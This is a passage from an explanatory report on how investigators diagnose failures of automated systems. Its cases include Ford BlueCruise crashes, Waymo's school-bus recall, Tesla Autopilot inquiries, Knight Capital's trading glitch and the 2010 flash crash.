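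The recall did not explain the cause either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Cruise named the collision detection subsystem as the component involved, but the entry under "Description of the Cause" is "NR". Koopman points out that it is also not known whether Cruise had identified the danger beforehand and accepted it or had never considered it. Answering that question would require the company's records of the hazards it had considered and of who had approved them, because training data alone would not be enough.

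## What could investigators conclude when a partly automated car recorded little?

Uber's and Cruise's cars kept long logs of what their software perceived, but a car sold to customers may keep data from only the last few seconds before a crash. US rules do not require it to record anything about its automation. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes, eight days apart, in which a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night without braking. Both Fords were running the same version of BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, but one recorded more about its crash than the other.

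BlueCruise keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. On highways that meet Ford's criteria, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks their gaze.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway. The Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit a Hyundai Elantra. According to the police, the Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

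### What each car recorded

| Record | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module: speed, pedals, steering | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module: gaze, one photograph | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| BlueCruise module: detected vehicle, warnings, road images | Nothing | Last 2 seconds |
| Driving data sent to Ford every second | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | None from this trip |
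| Alerts to the driver, sent to Ford | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |

Local police extracted the airbag module data on their own. The data show each car's speed and that neither driver braked or swerved. The NTSB needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data from the other two modules, one of which required a special tool from a supplier. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could even have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

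The BlueCruise module should have held the best evidence of what the car detected. In the San Antonio crash the module saved nothing, and the NTSB never determined why. Ford suggested that the crash cut off the module's power, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so at least part of the electrical system still worked.

### Why neither car braked

Each car had two systems that could slow it, the cruise control and the automatic emergency braking. At speeds above 65 mph, the cruise control was designed to ignore any vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this design because a misread sign or bridge could make the car brake suddenly in traffic. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed them even if the sensors had worked perfectly. Uber had cited a similar concern about false alarms as its reason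 for holding back braking in Tempe.

Emergency braking, by contrast, could detect vehicles, including stationary ones, up to the car's top speed, according to the owner's manual. It would brake only if the software that combined radar and camera data reached a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The Philadelphia log shows how far the system was from that threshold. It lists a moving vehicle ahead and to the right at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It then lists no vehicle for about a second. A stationary vehicle appears 0.4 seconds before impact, 49 feet (15 metres) away, with a confidence of 0.

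Braking could have done little by then. Even if the car had instantly begun slowing at 1 g, the rate the NTSB uses in its estimates for similar cars, it would have lost only about 9 mph in 0.4 seconds. The low confidence therefore matters less than the failure to detect the Elantra earlier. The module's image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead, with what looks like a person beside it, yet the camera software reported no threat.

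The NTSB thinks radar alone most likely produced the late detection, and suggests that this may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but can mistake a bridge for a stopped car. The explanation is plausible, but the confidence score adds little support, because the log also shows a score of 0 for the Genesis. To find out why the camera software missed the Elantra, investigators would have to replay the camera's images. The module had kept only a few, at 160 by 120 pixels, which is probably too little for a useful replay.

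The system also requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help the driver. The module stores such requests but not whether the car carried them out, so it is unknown whether she saw or heard a warning.

Investigators learned even less about the San Antonio crash. Data from the surviving modules show that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it. They don't show whether the car failed to detect the Honda or detected it and classified it as a false alarm. A failure to detect the Honda would call for better detection, while a misclassification would call for a different threshold. The Board cited the system's inability "to detect and respond to" the Honda, but the data establish only that the system didn't respond.

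For both crashes, the NTSB relied on what collision avoidance systems could generally do. US government tests of automatic braking for a stopped car had gone only up to 25 mph, and European tests to about 50 mph. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at highway speed at night. The Board concluded that both situations were "likely outside the capabilities" of the cars' systems.

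A lack of tests above 50 mph does not prove that a system fails at those speeds, and the NTSB did not test whether it does. Like the group studies in Ms Jones's case, the NTSB's evidence makes such a failure unsurprising but does not show what happened inside either car.

### What the drivers were doing

The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but the gaze data show that in the last five seconds before the crash he looked at the centre screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in glances of no more than 0.4 seconds. The NTSB also took the two earlier alerts into account and calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The highway was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds.

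The driver said he was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB could not read the screen's data, and Google did not supply the records of an internet phone number linked to his second phone. These gaps may be why the probable cause describes the distraction as "likely" from the navigation system, although investigators did not need the missing data to know where he was looking.

The driver-monitoring software had nonetheless classified him as attentive. It issued an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer.

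In Philadelphia, the software classified the driver as attentive with high confidence and recorded her gaze as forward for the full five seconds. But the photograph from two seconds before impact shows a dark, partly visible object in her left hand. Investigators seated a man in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The software consistently recorded him as looking at the windshield.

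The experiment shows that the log would have looked the same whether she was watching the road or reading her phone. The NTSB never obtained the phone, and the police could not download its contents, so the report describes phone use only as likely. The evidence of alcohol is firmer. The NTSB used a hospital test to estimate that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired.

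The Board also found that she had "adequate opportunity" to notice the stopped cars and begin to avoid them, though this is less certain than it sounds. On an empty road, she could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds at 71 mph, or almost 8 seconds at 45 mph. But the Genesis had been in front of her and may have hidden it. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes because the BlueCruise module kept only two seconds of data. The Genesis driver avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. In its analysis, the NTSB claims more narrowly that an attentive driver at the speed limit would likely have had time to react.

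### The two probable causes

In San Antonio, the Board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, likely from the navigation system. It said the driver was distracted because they relied too much on BlueCruise and had disengaged from driving. It also found that the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, contributed to the crash. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas standard, and the Board said he "may have" stopped there because of it.

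The Board found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol and distracted, likely by her phone. Cannabis may have worsened her impairment. The Board attributed the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. The contributing factors were her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's poor integration of its speed management with BlueCruise.

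The Board named the automation's failure to detect a stopped car as a contributing factor only in San Antonio, where the record of what the car detected was missing. In Philadelphia, where the log shows the late detection, it emphasized speed. One possible reason is its conclusion that at 45 mph the Ford's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

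The criticism of Ford's speed management holds even though some data is missing. Ford offered a form of cruise control that read the speed limit from road signs and a map, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could also set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit. No module recorded whether the feature was on in Philadelphia or what limit it had read. If it was on and had read the 45 mph signs, the highest setting would have been 65 mph. But the car's map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. The car's steady 71 to 72 mph is consistent with the feature being off or with it being on and using the wrong limit, both of which Ford's design allowed.

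The evidence for overreliance is weaker, particularly in Philadelphia. The San Antonio driver had driven his car for more than 11,000 miles and understood BlueCruise. The NTSB never interviewed the Philadelphia driver and did not know how much experience she had with the system. It inferred overreliance from one earlier alert and how she had probably held the phone.

In studies cited by the NTSB, drivers turned to other tasks more often when partial automation was on, which supports a general link between automation and inattention. But a drunk driver with a phone might have been just as inattentive in an ordinary car. The but-for test would require knowing how the driver would have driven without BlueCruise, which no recorder could show.

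### Why crash counts cannot rank carmakers

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when an employee monitoring an online forum found a post by the driver. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards from the NTSB, which had heard about it from a police officer asking for help with BlueCruise. The cars sent Ford data about driving and driver alerts, but that data did not show whether the airbags had deployed. The Philadelphia car placed an automatic emergency call, but the data it sent Ford about the call did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

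These delays affect the national figures. Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial driving automation was in use within the previous 30 seconds, but a company can report only the crashes it knows about. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla had learned of 83 per cent of its crashes from data its cars transmitted to the company, while at most two of Ford's reports came from such data.

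Suppose two carmakers each have 100 crashes that the reporting rule covers. One carmaker's cars report every airbag deployment, so it learns of 90 crashes. The other relies on complaints and news reports and learns of ten. The first carmaker's cars then appear nine times as dangerous. The NTSB considers the gap in reported crashes between Tesla and other carmakers too large to be explained by differences in their systems, and concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

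Better detection may not account for the whole gap. The NTSB's rounded percentages imply that without the crashes that companies learned of from their cars' data, about 750 reports would remain, about 400 of them Tesla's. Even that would not show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous, because the counts don't include how many miles drivers covered with each system on or what kinds of road they used. A report also establishes only that the automation was in use shortly before the crash, not that it caused the crash.

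### The recommendations after Williston

The NTSB had identified the problem nine years earlier. In 2016, a Tesla driver died in Williston, Florida, in the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated. In 2017, it recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand such crashes. It wanted NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars and ensure that investigators could read the data. It also recommended that carmakers report the miles driven with automation on, which would have made it possible to calculate crash rates.

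In 2024 NHTSA extended the period that ordinary crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but did not require them to record any automation data. It had planned to propose that requirement but dropped the plan in 2025. In its 2026 report, the NTSB closed all three of its 2017 recommendations with the status "unacceptable action" and replaced them with new ones.

Investigators can also learn more about the driver in some crashes than in others. In Williston, the driver failed to react to an obvious hazard, and the NTSB inferred from this that he was disengaged. The inference is reasonable, but it uses the failure to react as evidence of the inattention that is supposed to explain it. After a 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB could establish that the driver had been playing a game on his phone, using evidence that didn't depend on how he reacted.

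Data can also exist without reaching the people who need them. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's partial driving automation, killed a young woman in Key Largo, Florida. Tesla had said that it did not have certain data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* reportedly recovered them. The jury in the case, which was tried in federal court in Miami in 2025, held Tesla partly liable. The recovery of the data gives investigators a reason to examine a car's hardware themselves before accepting that its data are lost.

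### When records point away from the automation

Investigators have also used crash data to dispel suspicions about automation. In April 2021 a Tesla Model S crashed in Spring, Texas, killing two men. Local police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, which raised questions about Autopilot (Shepardson and Jin, Reuters, 2023). The NTSB found from the steering wheel's damage and the car's recorder that both front seats had been occupied and that the car had reached 67 mph. The driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash (Fortune, 2023).

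Investigators then tested a similar car on the same street. Autopilot combines cruise control with a steering function, and the NTSB (2021) found that the steering function was not available there. The final report, which Electrek quotes, attributes this to a lack of lane markings. Cruise control worked, but only up to about 30 mph, and it accelerated the test car more gently than the crashed car had accelerated, according to its recorder. Data from the crashed car also showed that Autopilot had never been used while that owner had the car, according to Shepardson and Jin. The Board found that the probable cause was the driver's speeding and loss of control while impaired.

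This evidence is stronger than the BlueCruise findings on emergency braking because investigators did not have to rely on one log or on Tesla's account. Even if the usage data were wrong, the road test ruled out Autopilot and the recorded speed ruled out cruise control.

The evidence from Katy, Texas, is less complete. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Investigators confirmed in the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced partial automation. But they found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator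 all the way down.

The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) drew the natural conclusion from the pedal reading, which, if correct, means that the driver, not the software, commanded the acceleration. The reading does not show why he pressed the pedal. He might have mistaken it for the brake, had a medical emergency or reacted to something the car had just done. The preliminary account does not cover what the software did in the moments before.

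Tesla had given its version four days after the crash, and the local news site Covering Katy described the NTSB's findings as independent corroboration. How independent they are depends on who decoded the data, and the NTSB did not identify who did in its short account. Tesla is a party to the investigation, alongside the county sheriff's office. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* reported a wait of 12 to 24 months for the final report.

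## What does it show when a software fix does not stop the failure?

When a company repairs a fault, it also tests its explanation of the failures. If the defect it named caused them, removing that defect should end them. Outsiders can see whether the failures stop, even if they can't see the company's logs. In a United States vehicle recall, the manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and offers a free remedy. For a software defect, the remedy is usually an update the company sends to the cars remotely.

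Failures can continue after an update because the diagnosis was wrong, because it was right but incomplete, or because the engineers repaired the right fault badly. Suppose the delivery robots still hit gates after their makers change the braking threshold they blamed. The real cause may have been sticking brakes. The threshold may have caused most of the collisions, while the detector also misses gates in low sun. Or the update may have failed to install on a third of the robots.

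The number of collisions before and after an update is a poor measure of whether the fix worked, because it also depends on how many gates the robots meet. If 20 collisions in 10,000 encounters become 15 in 30,000, the count has fallen by a quarter but the rate has fallen by three quarters. The rate can stay unchanged either because the diagnosis was wrong or because the repair was bad, and investigators need logs from before and after the update to tell which.

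| Explanation | Failures per encounter after the update | Logs of earlier failures | Logs of later failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Little change | Another cause at work | Same cause still at work |
| Incomplete diagnosis | Usually lower | Named defect at work in some | Another cause at work |
| Bad repair | May not change | Named defect at work | Named defect still at work |

They also need to know which software version each vehicle was running when it failed.

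### Waymo's diagnosis

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is extended. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo taxi reached a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

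Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. After that, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

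Cruise's recall filing had given no cause. Waymo also left the entry for the cause blank, but in describing the defect it explained the mechanism and part of its origin. An old rule about clearing the way began to cause harm when engineers changed the predictions that triggered it. Waymo did not explain what in the new method produced the wrong predictions.

The timing fits this account. Waymo deployed the August software widely in mid-September, and the first event it traced to the defect happened on 22 September. In October its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses. But American schools had also just reopened after the summer, so the cars were meeting more stopped buses. Waymo published no figures and did not say whether it had measured the rate per bus or per mile. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, the engineer who analysed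 the Cruise crash, asks whether the cars had been passing buses all along. If they had, the August release could not be the only cause.

Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The update also made other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses, so even if it had stopped the failures completely, that would not have shown that Waymo had found the right defect.

### Incidents after the update

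Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the update was sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Cameras on the district's buses had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. NHTSA's head of defect investigations cited that figure when she asked Waymo whether it had a fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

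The district wrote that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Claims Journal, 2025). Those five are weak evidence that the update didn't work, because the rollout lasted until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had the new software yet.

Later incidents are harder to explain away. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the district had counted 24 incidents by mid-January. The first 19 happened over about three months, and the other five over eight weeks that included two school holidays. The rate may have fallen, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met in either period.

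In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman tried to compare the cars with human drivers. The 24 violations came from a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 for every 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers in an area of about 700,000 people, or roughly one for every 100 residents. He concluded that Waymo did about ten times worse. But a taxi that drives all day meets many more buses than a private car that makes two trips, and his calculation does not allow for this.

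His objection to the diagnosis itself is stronger. He writes that many of the videos show Waymo cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the defect in the recall concerns cars that were stopped or stopping. The videos suggest a second fault but do not prove it, because a bus camera may miss part of a car's approach. He also objects that the cars were generally not blocking the bus when they moved off, but this is consistent with Waymo's account that the software wrongly calculated that they were.

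The recall report is another sign that the diagnosis was incomplete. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district alone had recorded 19 incidents by then or within a few days, so at least seven were not on Waymo's list. Some of these may not have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause.

The December recall report describes only the November update, which Waymo had finished installing more than three weeks before filing the report. The incidents of December and January are therefore evidence about one repair, although Koopman counts the update and the recall as two failed repairs.

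A week before the recall, NHTSA had already asked for most of the data needed to interpret that test. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and exactly which software it was running at each incident. It also requested video, an explanation of the software's decisions, and a list of relevant design changes since March 2020. With the answers, an engineer could calculate failures per encounter for each software version and check whether the rule about clearing the way had been active in each case.

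### The worker who answered "No"

In one incident after the update, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed from video. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, the worker replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

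The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), published two days later in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, acknowledges this further down, despite its incorrect headline. The investigation was still open in November 2026.

The worker's answer was wrong, and it probably passes the but-for test, since the car had stopped and would presumably have stayed stopped after a "Yes". But an explanation that goes no further ends with the last person in the chain, as the health-care inquiries that Wong and Pawlicki criticise often did.

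That account does not explain why the car needed to ask a remote worker about the bus. The bus had strobing red lights and two extended stop arms, in clear weather and daylight. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that its cars turn to remote workers in situations the cars cannot handle, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The question therefore suggests that the software had not established whether the signals were on. Reuters reported that passing cars had prompted the question (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*), but the NTSB gives only the order of events, without saying that the passing cars led to the question.

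The NTSB also does not describe what the worker could see. A single frame can show a flashing light at a moment when it is off, and a small or delayed picture might hide a stop arm. If the worker had a clear live view, the worker's answer looks like the result of carelessness or poor training. If not, the fault lies largely in the equipment. In December, NHTSA had asked Waymo for all video of remote workers' involvement in such incidents and for documents on how it designs their interface. That material should show which explanation is closer to the truth.

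Outsiders also cannot tell whether this worker's mistake was rare or routine without knowing how often remote workers step in. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies for that figure, and all seven refused to provide it.

Waymo had built a system in which one wrong answer from a remote worker could let the car proceed past a stopped bus. It could have required a second worker to agree, or kept the car still until the bus folded its stop arms. Cruise's taxi had moved off after a collision before any person could intervene. Waymo's car did wait for a person, but nothing else held it back when that person was wrong. NHTSA had asked in its letter for the criteria that allow a car or a remote worker to decide to pass a stopped bus, but the NTSB's account does not include them.

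In the Austin event, as in the defect described in the recall, a car stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early, but the mechanism appears to be different. Waymo's repair stopped its software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for a bus with active signals. In January the software asked a remote worker whether the signals were active, and after the answer "No" the repaired rule may never have applied. The recall report does not mention remote workers. On this evidence, an incomplete diagnosis explains the event better than a bad repair, though only the car's logs could confirm it.

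Waymo told an Austin television station in January that it had worked with the district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights. In an article posted by the Oregon Legislature, a man who had supplied seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars said two or three more violations followed.

### Recall query RQ26006

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Query RQ26006 covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will also try to determine what caused the incidents after the remedy, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes from the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number" of incidents,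 "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total confidential.

Most incidents can fall after a remedy even if it greatly reduced how often they happen. Only about three months passed between the August release and the end of the rollout, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. Suppose Waymo's cars passed ten buses a month for two months before the remedy and five a month for eight school months after it. Two thirds of the incidents would then fall after the remedy, although the monthly number had halved. Changes in the size of the fleet and in how many buses carry cameras would distort the comparison further.

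The majority does show that the remedy did not end the failures. Either Waymo had not found every cause or the remedy did not work. NHTSA is looking for the causes of the later incidents, which implies that it has not accepted Waymo's explanation.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If a later update caused this, comparing it with the November update could help identify the fault that the November update did not fix. But citations are an incomplete measure, because they depend on someone recording the car and a local authority acting on the recording, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

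### Closed freeway lanes and Tesla's Autopilot

Waymo's cars have also had repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes. According to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the root causes, decided on a recall on 8 June 2026, and began installing new software on 16 June. It started to return to freeways nine days later. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. The department said three Waymo cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

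Waymo then filed a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If the three cars were running the June software, the first fix or the diagnosis behind it was inadequate. Waymo was still developing the new fix, so its latest explanation of the failure had not yet been tested in the same way. Keeping the cars off freeways had removed the danger whether or not the diagnosis was right.

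Tesla's recall of Autopilot is harder to interpret because the remedy was meant to change what drivers do. In investigation EA22002, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and considered 467 of them relevant. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how freely they could use it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and added warnings and checks on the driver. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It soon counted 20 crashes in updated cars.

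The 20 crashes after the update cannot be compared with the earlier 467, which NHTSA had selected from more than five years of reports. Calculating crash rates would require the miles driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. A crash after the update might therefore mean that the warnings did not work, that the driver had turned part of the remedy off, or that inattention was not the cause. To distinguish between these explanations, NHTSA would need to know each car's settings, whether it gave a warning, and what the driver did next.

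## Why was one trading failure explained fully while another is still disputed?

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, began sending the stock exchanges far too many orders. Knight's staff hurried to fix it, but they spread the fault and made the problem worse. In about 45 minutes, the program traded 397 million shares while processing 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

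The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced Knight Capital's trading failure to specific code and decisions in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). No one has done this for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators, prosecutors, economists and the exchange where it began have given different explanations.

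The difficulty of interpreting learned models does not explain this contrast. Knight's program and the selling program at the centre of the official account of the flash crash both followed fixed rules that programmers had written. Some other firms trading on the day of the flash crash may have used statistical models, but the main published accounts do not describe their software.

### How Knight's program lost count

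Knight's order router, called SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it was filled. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100 and then stop. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had once kept a running count of the shares traded so that it would stop when the order was filled. In four steps over nine years, Knight disabled that count and then accidentally reactivated Power Peg.

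- In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code. It did not test Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that the function would no longer stop when an order was full.
- In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. To switch the new code on, it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had formerly switched on Power Peg. It intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.
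- From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router. The 212 orders produced about 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 each.

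Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and the flag now switched it on there too.

Knight's staff had missed an earlier warning. In the hour and a half before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent them 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The same botched installation had triggered the emails, although they concerned a separate group of orders. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

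### Why the SEC could explain all four levels

Trading records and the times of the emails established the sequence of events. The SEC identified the mechanism from the code and an unusually good comparison between eight servers that did the same job. Seven had the new code, and at first only the one without it failed. When Knight removed the new code from the other seven during live trading, they began to fail too, which in effect tested the explanation by accident.

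The code's history showed where the failure began. Each of the four steps also passes the but-for test. Power Peg could not have run if Knight had deleted it in 2003, and it would have stopped at the right number of shares if Knight had left the counter in place. It would not have been switched on if Knight had used a new flag, and it would have been removed if Knight had completed the installation. An engineer can check these claims against the code, because the code follows fixed rules and handles the same order the same way every time.

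The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure for installing code on the router, did not require a second technician to review the work and had no automatic check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. Its main monitoring tool did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

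Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" from recurring.

The SEC was firm about which controls Knight lacked but less certain about what would have prevented the failure. It wrote that a simple double-check "could have" revealed the missed server, which leaves open that a second technician might have overlooked it too. It also did not explain why Knight left Power Peg in place for nine years. The SEC's case concerned a rule on brokers' risk controls, so the agency concentrated on the controls that the rule required. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that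 rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them.

The SEC was least precise about events outside the firm. It said that in 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and "contributed" to price moves of more than 5 per cent, but it did not estimate what the prices would have been without Knight. Other firms were reacting to Knight's orders and to one another, and Knight's files did not contain those firms' code. Explaining the flash crash mainly requires explaining reactions of this kind.

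### One large sale on 6 May 2010

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's central narrative, which begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only electronically, on a Chicago exchange that CME Group operates. On 6 May, each contract was worth a little over $50,000.

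Prices were already falling that day on bad news about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The joint report did not name the company. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that other outlets had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

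The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, it sold about 35,000 contracts, the price of the E-mini fell by 5.1 per cent, and buyers withdrew. At 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. CME's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

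Individual companies' shares recovered more slowly. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016).

The rule was dangerous because it treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. In a panic, volume can rise because traders rapidly pass the same contracts to one another, even as willing buyers disappear. In this example with round numbers, the market trades 100,000 contracts in the minute before the table begins, and volume then triples for two minutes.

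| Minute | Market volume | Program's sales | Program's share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 2 | 300,000 | 9,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 300,000 | 27,000 | 9% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 27,000 | 27% |

If volume triples from 100,000 to 300,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales rise from 9,000 to 27,000 in the next minute, whether or not anyone wants to buy. Actual volume was lower, averaging a little over 40,000 contracts a minute while the program ran, but the rule worked the same way.

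The program's own sales also add to the volume that determines how much it sells next. Suppose other traders would exchange *B* contracts a minute without it, and each contract it sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in total, because the buyer sells it on. If volume was *V* in one minute, it will be *B* + 0.09*kV* in the next. Volume settles only about 10 per cent above *B* if *k* is 1, but about 82 per cent above if *k* is 5. If *k* is greater than about 11, volume keeps growing until the program has finished selling or something interrupts it.

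How much the rule fed back on itself therefore depends on *k*. To measure *k*, investigators would have to know which trades were reactions to the program's sales, and trade records do not show this.

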